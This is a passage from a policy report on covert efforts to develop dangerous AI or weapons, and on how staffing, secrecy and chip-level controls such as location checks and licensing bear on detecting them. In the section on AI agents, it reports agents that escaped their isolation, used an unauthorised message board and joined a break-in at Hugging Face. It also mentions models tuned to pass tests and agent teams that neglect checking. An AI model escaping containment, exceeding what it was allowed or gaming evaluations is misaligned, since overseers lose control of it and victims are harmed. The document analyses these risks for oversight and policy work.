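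The theory can explain almost any failure afterwards, because most failed projects were badly managed in some way. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effects of secrecy from those of poor leadership, weak science or bad luck. A group that fails can also try again. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged that making chemical and biological agents was within the reach of non-state groups. Although most of Aum's attempts came to nothing, it needed only one to work, and it kept going through failures and accidents until the police stopped it.

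### The programmes nobody found

These conclusions all come from programmes that were discovered. Any that stayed hidden may have been smaller, more careful or better managed. When the House committee published its report, its chairman said nobody knew how many other secret laboratories there were in the United States. The county sheriff told the Fresno Bee that there were probably others. That was a guess, but the Las Vegas house makes it more reasonable.

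The number of undiscovered programmes depends on the share that investigators find. If that share is *p*, *n* known cases imply about *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* unknown ones. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the 2001 letters. If investigators find half of such attempts, there have probably been about two more, and if they find a tenth, about eighteen more. Nobody has a good estimate of *p*, and two cases are too few to support one.

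Some programmes were discovered only because of an unrelated event. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made more than 700 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene by restaurant staff, and the attack was discovered a year later, after the guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. Iraq worked secretly on uranium enrichment in the 1980s while international inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, and outsiders learned how much it had done only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and announced this in 1993, after dismantling them. Foreign governments had long suspected South Africa but had not known how many weapons it had.

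The missing cases also distort the figures for how long programmes last. The four cases here stayed hidden for between two and 16 years. Leaving out any programme that has been running for 30 years and is still secret lowers the average, though the table also omits programmes that collapsed unnoticed after a few months, which raises it.

The bias is smaller for successes that are hard to hide. If a hidden group had killed thousands of people with a biological weapon, the world would have noticed, even if it did not know whom to blame. The lack of such an attack suggests that any undiscovered groups that wanted to carry one out have failed so far, have given up or are still working on it. It is much weaker evidence about research that does not end in an attack. A secret team that trained a model and quietly used it for fraud or stock trading might never do anything that made outsiders look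 for it.

### How AI work differs

The biggest difference between these weapons programmes and AI is how easily the technology can be copied. Iran needed almost two decades to get from Khan's drawings to enriched uranium, and Stepnogorsk needed years even with experienced staff. An AI model is a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. The barrier that stopped Libya therefore hardly exists for an actor who only wants to use or adapt an existing model.

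Training a new model still takes practical knowledge. Published papers describe a model's design much better than they describe how engineers keep thousands of chips working together for months, or how they decide which problems to ignore. The 61-fold gap in efficiency between developers suggests that some know a good deal that others don't. A secret team with a large cluster could end up in a position like Libya's, with expensive hardware it can't use well.

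AI researchers also find out quickly whether their work is any good. Aum could not easily test a biological weapon without attacking someone or endangering its own members, and it apparently did not realise that its anthrax was harmless. An AI team can score a model in an afternoon, and even a patron with no scientific training can try it. So a failing team would have more trouble hiding its lack of progress than Endo had, although it could mislead the patron by tuning the model to the tests.

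Physical evidence helped expose several of the weapons programmes. Aum left sarin in the soil, anthrax released at Sverdlovsk killed people living downwind, and the germs in Las Vegas remained in a garage long after they were needed. AI research causes no such contamination, and a team can wipe its disks in hours.

An inspector would also find secret AI research harder to recognise than a secret biology lab. Harper didn't need to know any biology to see that sick mice and vials marked "HIV" did not belong in a supposedly empty warehouse. A room full of servers is legal almost everywhere and looks much the same whether it is used to predict the weather or to help plan an attack. The FBI closed its inquiry into Reedley because it saw no weapons of mass destruction, and it would be even more likely to lose interest in a small company with computers and a plausible business plan.

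A large AI programme is easier to control than a nuclear one only in its supplies. When governments restricted centrifuge parts, Khan's network taught a Malaysian workshop to make them, but no workshop can make an advanced AI chip. This bottleneck hardly affects small orders, however, and the biological supplies at Reedley were no better controlled than small chip orders are. According to the committee, Zhu's companies bought germs from respected American laboratories, and federal tracking covers only a short list of the most dangerous germs.

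An AI programme would probably also be easier to hide because it could finish sooner. Weapons work usually took years, which gave neighbours, customers and defectors many chances to expose it. Adapting a downloaded model may take weeks, and a project on new algorithms could produce something useful within a year or two. Either could be finished before a chance discovery like the one that exposed Reedley. An actor trying to stay at the frontier would not have this advantage, because the work would never end.

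Someone who wants a biological weapon loses most of these advantages when the work moves from the computer to the laboratory. Aum's biological work failed at that stage, which is also when a programme starts to give off smells, make employees sick and arouse neighbours' suspicion.

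## Whether people could be recruited at a distance and kept in the dark

Anyone who works for a covert programme could later talk about it. To reduce that risk, the organiser could hire people through handlers and tell them little about the work. North Korea and Russia have both used paid strangers this way, and recent court cases show how the arrangements worked. But most of those jobs were routine programming or crude sabotage, and research is more demanding.

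### What the staff would know

Some staff would know the purpose of the work, some would suspect it, and some would believe a cover story.

| What staff know | Example | What they can do for the programme | How they might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true purpose | Aum Shinrikyo's scientists | Choose what to try and judge the results | Describe all of it to the authorities |
| Enough to be suspicious | Zhu's employees in California | Follow instructions, usually without asking useful questions | Resign, or talk when the police question them |
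| Only a cover story | Freelancers who unknowingly do a North Korean worker's job | Complete tasks that make sense on their own | Mention the work to anyone, because they see nothing to hide |

A cover story for AI research can hide only the owner or the purpose, because researchers know when they are training a model. That may be enough, since most AI research is lawful. A front company could hire engineers to improve training methods, pay them properly and let them think they work for an ordinary start-up. The lie is harder to keep up when the work suggests a weapon. Someone preparing data on dangerous germs might believe for a while that it was for a vaccine project, but would eventually see which questions the employer wanted the model to answer.

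### North Koreans in Western jobs

North Korea has thousands of IT workers who get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and send their pay to the government. The employer mails a laptop to what it thinks is the employee's home. An American helper keeps the laptop running there, often alongside many others in a "laptop farm", while the worker uses it from abroad.

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both from New Jersey, were sentenced in April 2026 to nine years and almost eight years in prison for one of the schemes in that announcement. The scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced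 for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

In October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors allege that this group held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 to 2025 and collected about $3 million (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Both schemes earned roughly $40,000 to $50,000 per company, less than most American programmers earn in a year, so many of the jobs probably ended within months.

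Personal acquaintance and face-to-face meetings mattered in the New Jersey scheme, even though the business was built on remote work. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in it, including a former classmate Wang knew was North Korean. Wang also managed at least five helpers in the United States, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes.

North Korean programmers often have a manager close by as well. The US Treasury accuses Kim Ki Hyok of leading a group of them in Russia, monitoring them and making sure they meet earnings targets (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). In a Georgia case, the Justice Department alleges that North Korean workers travelled to the United Arab Emirates and worked there as a team in one place. A private actor who hired strangers online would not have this kind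 of supervision over them.

These schemes mainly deceive the employers, since the North Korean workers know who they work for. The American helpers and freelance subcontractors are a better comparison for staff who don't know the purpose of their work. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that some helpers know what they are part of and others do not. The recruiters look for people short of money and back up their requests with invented life stories and fake companies. According to Otto, some North Korean workers also hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job. The American company thinks it employs an American, and the freelancer may not know that North Korea gets the money.

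Recruiting people at a distance works for ordinary software tasks, which a client can specify in writing and check on delivery. But people who help only for money may want to stop. The FBI has seen North Korean workers threaten their American helpers with violence to make them continue, and such threats give helpers a strong reason to go to the police.

Some employers have caught impostors after hiring them. Amazon caught a contractor whose keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, too long for someone working in the United States, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025). The security firm KnowBe4 hired a North Korean who had passed its background checks, and found out when the new hire began loading malware. Amazon says it blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants in about 18 months, but companies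 cannot know how many impostors they have missed.

In a covert AI programme, the employer would be deceiving the staff rather than the other way round. The staff would be worse than Amazon at detecting the deception, because few people investigate a company that has offered them a job, and they would have no security department to do it for them. But they would have far longer to notice that the company has no customers, or that their pay comes from a business they have never heard of.

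A rogue actor could also place workers inside an AI company instead of building its own team. Schmidt warned that North Korean applicants increasingly seek AI jobs. In the New Jersey scheme, a worker gained access to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment, and took export-controlled technical data. One insider could steal methods that a small team would need years to discover. However, the theft would give the victim a reason to investigate.

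### Paid sabotage in Europe

European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers since 2022, and Russia has increasingly paid other people to do their work. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank Globsec keep a count of attacks linked to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents in the four years to February 2026 and 172 people who took part. About 95 per cent of these people had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Almost all took part at least partly for money, and handlers often began with a small, simple task before offering more money for something more serious.

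How much the recruits knew varied with the job. The youngest, some of them 16 or 17, often didn't know who the real client was. In one case, handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group for an attack on a house, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. By contrast, all but one of the 26 recruits who supported the Kremlin knew they were working for Russian intelligence. ICCT thinks they were paid comparatively well because they would take on more sophisticated attacks. If handlers need informed recruits for a complicated arson, a rogue actor will probably need them for research too.

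A single operation can include both recruits who know whom they are working for and recruits who don't. In March 2024 three young people set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. According to the British investigation cited in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), they did not know they were working for Russia. Dylan Earl, the 20-year-old who organised the attack, did know. Sahuquillo writes that the Russian paramilitary group Wagner reached Earl through Telegram, but ICCT says that Earl's group approached the Russians.

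Security officials disagree about how well this works. A German source in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* calls low-level agents "cheap, fast and safe". Western officials in Kyiv Post's *Russia Uses Wagner Network for Sabotage in Europe, Western Intel Says* say that loosely connected agents make Russia's role easier to deny but often reduce secrecy and effectiveness, and that the authorities have stopped many plots. Both could be right, because the recruits take most of the risk. Russia can replace a lost arsonist within a week, but a research programme that lost its staff every few months would make little progress.

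ICCT's list can't show how often a sponsor stays hidden, because it includes only cases that investigators linked to Russia. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone responsible, so some of those attempts may have had sponsors who will never be found.

### Directing research instead of errands

A handler with no technical knowledge can confirm an arson from a phone video and can usually tell whether a piece of software works. Research is harder to direct because each result changes what to try next. If an experiment fails, the idea may be bad or the code may contain a mistake, and someone has to work out which.

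A patron can receive a model's test scores anywhere in the world, but needs at least one person who understands them, sees most of the results and decides how to use the chips. That person would be very hard to deceive about the project's purpose. Realistically, then, a small group would know the purpose and the other staff would know less.

Distance itself is a minor obstacle. Many lawful software companies employ people who have never met but can discuss problems freely online. A covert programme loses much of the benefit of open discussion if it forbids its staff to talk to each other.

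Remote work still depends on people near the equipment, who are the easiest to arrest. The two Wangs are in prison, but eight other defendants in their case were still at large in April 2026. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two more American hosts, whose sentences were the seventh and eighth of this kind in five months. A programme with its own chips would also need someone on site to accept deliveries, deal with the landlord and replace broken parts. Renting chips avoids this, but gives the cloud provider a record of the work.

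### What compartmentalisation costs

Compartmentalisation limits what any one person can reveal, but also what they can contribute. In a group of twenty researchers, there are 190 pairs who could discuss their work. If the organiser splits the group into four closed teams of five, only 40 of those pairs can still talk directly, and the rest have to go through a manager.

Two teams may then run the same failed experiment because neither hears about the other's work, which is especially wasteful for a small programme with few chips to spare. Mistakes also go uncorrected for longer, and new staff learn slowly if they have only four colleagues to ask.

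The Manhattan Project shows how dangerous it can be to keep workers in the dark. In a lecture published as *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what the uranium was for, or that the way they handled it could start a nuclear chain reaction as the amounts grew. The army had to let scientists from Los Alamos explain the danger.

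Feynman's other example concerns young technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing why. They completed three problems in nine months. After the security officers let Feynman tell them about the bomb, they began to improve the methods themselves and completed nine problems in three months. This is one man's recollection, and the group also learned to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose may not explain all of the ninefold increase in speed. Still, the example suggests that people solve problems better when they know the purpose of the work.

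People working in secret can still have good ideas. In the early 1970s, staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ made little use of the discovery and kept it secret until 1997. American academics found it independently within a few years and published it, and others made it the basis of internet security. A covert AI team could have an equally good idea and fail to see its importance, because so few people could build on it.

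How much isolating staff harms the work depends on the actor's aim. An actor with the small aim may need only a few people, who could all know everything. A larger programme could separate data labelling and server maintenance from the rest, because isolation does those jobs little harm. It does the most harm to the search for new algorithms, which is the main work of the middle aim.

### How many people can keep a secret

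Even the Manhattan Project leaked often. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a declassified official history in which security agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the American South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

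The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, so each year there was very roughly one leak for every 200 workers. Yet the public did not learn of the bomb until the United States used it. The army had agents to follow up each leak, and it could threaten offenders with the Espionage Act. But according to the official history, people kept the secret largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. A private organiser could not ask the authorities to chase a leak, and would have to rely on money, fear or shared belief.

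Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how the risk of exposure grows with the number of people and with time. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that huge scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not last. The model gives the probability *L* that at least one insider has exposed the secret after *t* years:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

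Here *N* is the number of people who know, and *p* is each person's chance of giving the secret away in a year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 in a million for the NSA case to about 245 in a million for the FBI case.

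At the highest rate, *φ* is about 0.0049 for 20 people. Over five years *tφ* is 0.024, so the risk of exposure is about 2.4 per cent. The table gives the five-year risk for both rates and for a programme a hundred times larger.

| Leak rate per person per year | 20 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 × 10^-6 (NSA) | 0.04% | 4% |
| 2.45 × 10^-4 (FBI) | 2.4% | 86% |

The leak rates that make a team of 20 look almost perfectly safe are little better than guesses. Grimes estimated each rate from a single case, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50 per cent when the scandal broke. For the NSA, Grimes assumed that all 30,000 staff knew about the surveillance. Grimes acknowledges that far fewer probably did, but chose the larger number because it gives a lower leak rate, which favours the conspirators. If only 300 people had known, the rate would be a hundred times higher,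 and the five-year risk for a team of 20 would be 4 per cent instead of 0.04 per cent.

The estimate is also biased in the other direction, because Grimes could use only conspiracies that somebody had exposed. Including those that stayed secret would lower it. The three cases also involve government employees, who had careers and pensions to protect. Strangers hired over the internet might be quicker to talk, or might know too little to reveal anything useful.

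Two of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It treats a single leak as fatal, but the Manhattan Project survived hundreds. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the scandal in the FBI's forensic work, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors before it became public. The model also treats leaks as independent, as does Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), but a quarrel over money or a round of dismissals could make several people talk at once. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the building inspector in Reedley.

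The model is more useful for comparing programmes than for predicting whether a particular one will leak. When the risk is small, the risk is roughly *p* × *N* × *t*, so halving either the staff or the duration halves it. Twenty people working for five years are about as likely to leak as 100 people working for one. This favours the small aim, which may need a handful of people for a few months, over trying to stay at the frontier for years.

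Staff who believe a cover story can still give a programme away. They may describe the job on a public CV or complain about it to a friend, and the ministers who preached about uranium did not know that they were repeating anything secret. Compartmentalisation may therefore reduce the risk less than Grimes's model suggests, because *N* in that model includes only the people who know the secret.

### Whether anyone would notice the hiring

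An organiser who wanted experienced AI researchers would have a fairly small number to choose from. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands, though the count ranges from a few thousand, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes all software engineers and chip company employees. Under an agreement that restricted research, governments could interview the most important researchers and check financial records for signs of hiring. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. Researchers who knew about the stings would be wary of any anonymous job offer.

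Twenty people are less than 0.1 per cent of 30,000, and researchers often change jobs. Without an agreement, the authorities would have little reason to ask where the recruits had gone. Former colleagues would be more likely to notice, particularly if someone well known joined an unknown company. The organiser could choose less prominent people, but they might also be less able.

An actor with the small aim would avoid most of this problem. Many ordinary software engineers can adapt a downloaded model, so the actor could hire from a pool of millions that no government could watch closely. An actor with the large aim would need many specialists in running big clusters, and their current employers would soon notice if several left together.

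### Whether AI agents could replace the staff

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could let a very small team do the work of a large one. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians first proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the computer-checked proof in 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

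That task suited agents unusually well because mathematicians already knew the argument and a program checked every step, so one person could trust the result without reading all of it. AI research has no equivalent check, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

Agents can supply original ideas too. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited an OpenAI model with the main ideas and said their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. A covert team with the middle aim may therefore no longer need 20 inventive researchers, though it would still need someone who could recognise a good result.

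Agents remain unreliable at much ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3 per cent of projects. The best agent a year earlier scored only 2.5 per cent, so a team that planned to rely on agents might not have to wait long for them to become reliable enough.

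Teams of agents can also neglect checking, as badly run human teams do. Srinivasan and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that agents working together on software and consulting tasks checked less than a single agent did, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Assigning clear responsibility helped, for example by naming one agent as safety lead. A person who left dozens of agents unsupervised for weeks could end up with a lot of research that nobody had properly checked.

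AI agents could also attract attention. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. If a covert programme's agents did something similar, the victim would look for whoever was responsible.

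A team that replaced some of its staff with AI agents would have fewer people who could tell friends or former colleagues about the project. If another company hosted the agents, that company could read the team's requests. Running the agents on a downloaded model would avoid this exposure.

Suppose AI agents let three people do in one year what would otherwise take 20 people five years. The programme would need three person-years of secrecy instead of 100, so under Grimes's model the risk of a leak would be about a thirtieth of what it would otherwise be, whatever the true leak rate is. It would also have fewer salaries to pay through shell companies and fewer newcomers to vet. However, each of the three would know almost everything about the programme, so a single informant could reveal nearly all of it to investigators. The three would need to trust each other completely, which would be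 hard to achieve if the organiser hired strangers through a handler.

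## What controls built into chips could prevent

A covert programme with three loyal members might never leak, but it would still need chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware (the chip's low-level software) that reports on or limits how the owner uses the chip. It could confirm where the chip is, stop it from working without permission, or limit how many chips can work together. Most proposals also include a registry of who owns each chip. All of these controls depend on the chip's security, which a skilled team with physical access to the chip might defeat.

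### Location verification

Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual proposal, in which trusted "landmark" servers at known places send signals ("pings") to the chips. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back.
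3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was new.
4. The server measures how long the reply took and works out the greatest distance it could have come from.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the calculation is:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 6 milliseconds. Light travels 1,800 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China or on Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island. Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

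A slow reply reveals much less about where a chip is. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away in southern China or in Malaysia on a congested network. Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so the method works best with a server close to where the chip should be.

The method's precision is limited because each extra tenth of a millisecond of delay adds 15 kilometres to the maximum distance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, which is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to find a particular warehouse. GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak inside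 a data centre and are easy to fake.

Researchers mostly agree that location verification is feasible, though they differ on the cost. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank study, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so a firmware update could be enough, and fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world with good accuracy.

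CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. CSET still prefers pings to the other remote methods it compared, such as video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips for examination. It also wants physical inspections, because a missing or slow reply to a ping is only a lead that somebody has to investigate.

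Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm each other's presence. These checks show that the machines are still together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

### A registry from factory to owner

Knowing where a chip is has little use without a record of where it should be. A registry would provide that record, and seven of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. The factory would record each chip's identity, and the companies that test it, package it and build it into a server would add their own entries. Every seller would then report the buyer, and the final owner would report where the chip is kept.

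CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several sales. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise, each dealer in a long chain could say that the next one was responsible.

A registry combined with location checks would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme harder to hide. A non-working replica of a server can't sign a reply to a location check, and the registry would have listed every chip that failed to respond. Inspectors could have asked to see those machines instead of counting boxes in a warehouse.

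The registry would name the company that bought the chips, but not who owned that company. If a nominee signs for a shell company, the entry is accurate but hides the beneficial owner. The registry would also start with large gaps, because many existing chips have no known owner.

A chip registry needs no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory, along with controls on transfers and on the factories themselves, is technically sufficient to keep the chips from anyone who isn't monitored. But they leave out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which are probably harder to overcome. A worldwide registry would need honest reports from thousands of resellers, including some in countries that profit from the trade.

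### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless someone renews its permission to run. It works much like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. A licensing body signs a message that names the chip and states how much computing it may do.
2. The owner loads this licence onto the chip, by hand if the site has no internet connection.
3. The firmware checks the signature and keeps count of the chip's work.
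4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

Suppose each licence allows an H100 to perform 10^21 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, the chip would use this up in about 29 days of continuous work. A cluster of 1,000 chips would therefore need new licences before it could go past 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty would ban a training run.

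Licensing's big advantage over the other controls is that it can work even if nobody finds the chip. A stolen or smuggled chip would lose most of its value when its licence expired. A buyer who could not safely contact the licensing body to renew the licence would have only a few weeks of computing.

A front company with a believable business could apply for renewals like any other customer. The licence would limit how much computing its chips did but wouldn't show what the computing was for. A thousand chips used to answer customers' questions would use up their allowance in much the same way as a thousand chips used to train a secret model.

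Three of the eight proposals include offline licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 firmware design and expect licensing to reduce how often inspectors must be present, but it remains a proposal. Owners of chips already in use would have to install new firmware to add it, and an owner with something to hide would have no reason to do so.

### Limits on cluster size and reports of use

The most ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip enforces rules on it. The processor could, for example, save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

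Slowing a cluster's outside connections can limit its size. Chips training a model together constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's parameters, but a model that only answers questions needs to send and receive little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else.

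A model with 70 billion parameters and a two-byte gradient for each has 140 gigabytes of gradients, which would take about 19 minutes to send over an outside connection of one gigabit a second. Ordinary training needs such an exchange after every step, and a long run has many thousands of steps. The same connection could carry about 20 million words of text a second, so the chips could still serve many users.

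A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about seven and a half months to perform 10^24 FLOP, and around 620 years for 10^27. A limit on how fast such groups can exchange data would therefore be a serious obstacle to training a frontier model. But engineers keep finding ways to train over slow connections by exchanging less data, so a limit that works today could become too loose within a few years.

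The secure processor could also help inspectors check what a data centre has been computing. It could confirm that a chip's memory matches the work the owner declared, without revealing trade secrets. Inspectors would then add up the verified hours and work out whether the remaining hours were enough for a forbidden training run.

Even a small share of unverified chip time can be enough to reach the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verified 90 per cent of those hours, the other 72,000 would still allow about that much computation.

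A report of this kind can confirm that the declared program ran, but it gives little evidence of why someone ran it. A team working on vaccines and a team working on a weapon might adapt the same model with many of the same scientific papers. An inspector would have little chance of telling them apart without reading the data, which the privacy protection that makes the system acceptable to companies is designed to prevent.

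*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. It says most of the methods it covers still need years of research. Limits on outside connections are closer to ready because they would need only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to visit the site and keep monitoring it.

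### Where things stand in late 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include regular location checks, export certificates and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The bill lets companies choose their method, including physical checks, according to Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

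Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, though its prospects had improved. In November lawmakers were considering three chip-security bills, including this one, for the annual defence act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills on chip sales to China for the same act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP also wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act.

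The chip industry has opposed the bill. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia has acknowledged that a system for sending limited data, including a chip's location, would be technically feasible. These accounts weaken the industry's objection about feasibility, at least for a basic location check.

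Nvidia has built its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. It uses data sent by the servers and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Mujtaba reported in December 2025, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, that the software would have no "kill switch", a means of turning chips off remotely. It became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

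On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI had counted worldwide, which include other makers' chips.

The new requirement would miss many covert programmes. It does not apply to American neoclouds or to companies anywhere that buy chips only for their own use. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed replies work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

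Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a large trial of location checks, but Nvidia's announcement gives no figures for the system's accuracy or the number of missing chips it has found. CSET recommends a testing period in which companies try different methods before BIS requires any of them.

So far, ordinary inspections have a better-documented record than controls built into chips. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Nvidia's staff, when visiting Megaspeed's data centres, felt that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A location check might have raised the same suspicion sooner, but someone would still have had to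 open the boxes.

### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system that bypasses its normal security. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, the chip made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

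Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires none of these things. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). The clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding such a feature voluntarily or Congress from requiring one later.

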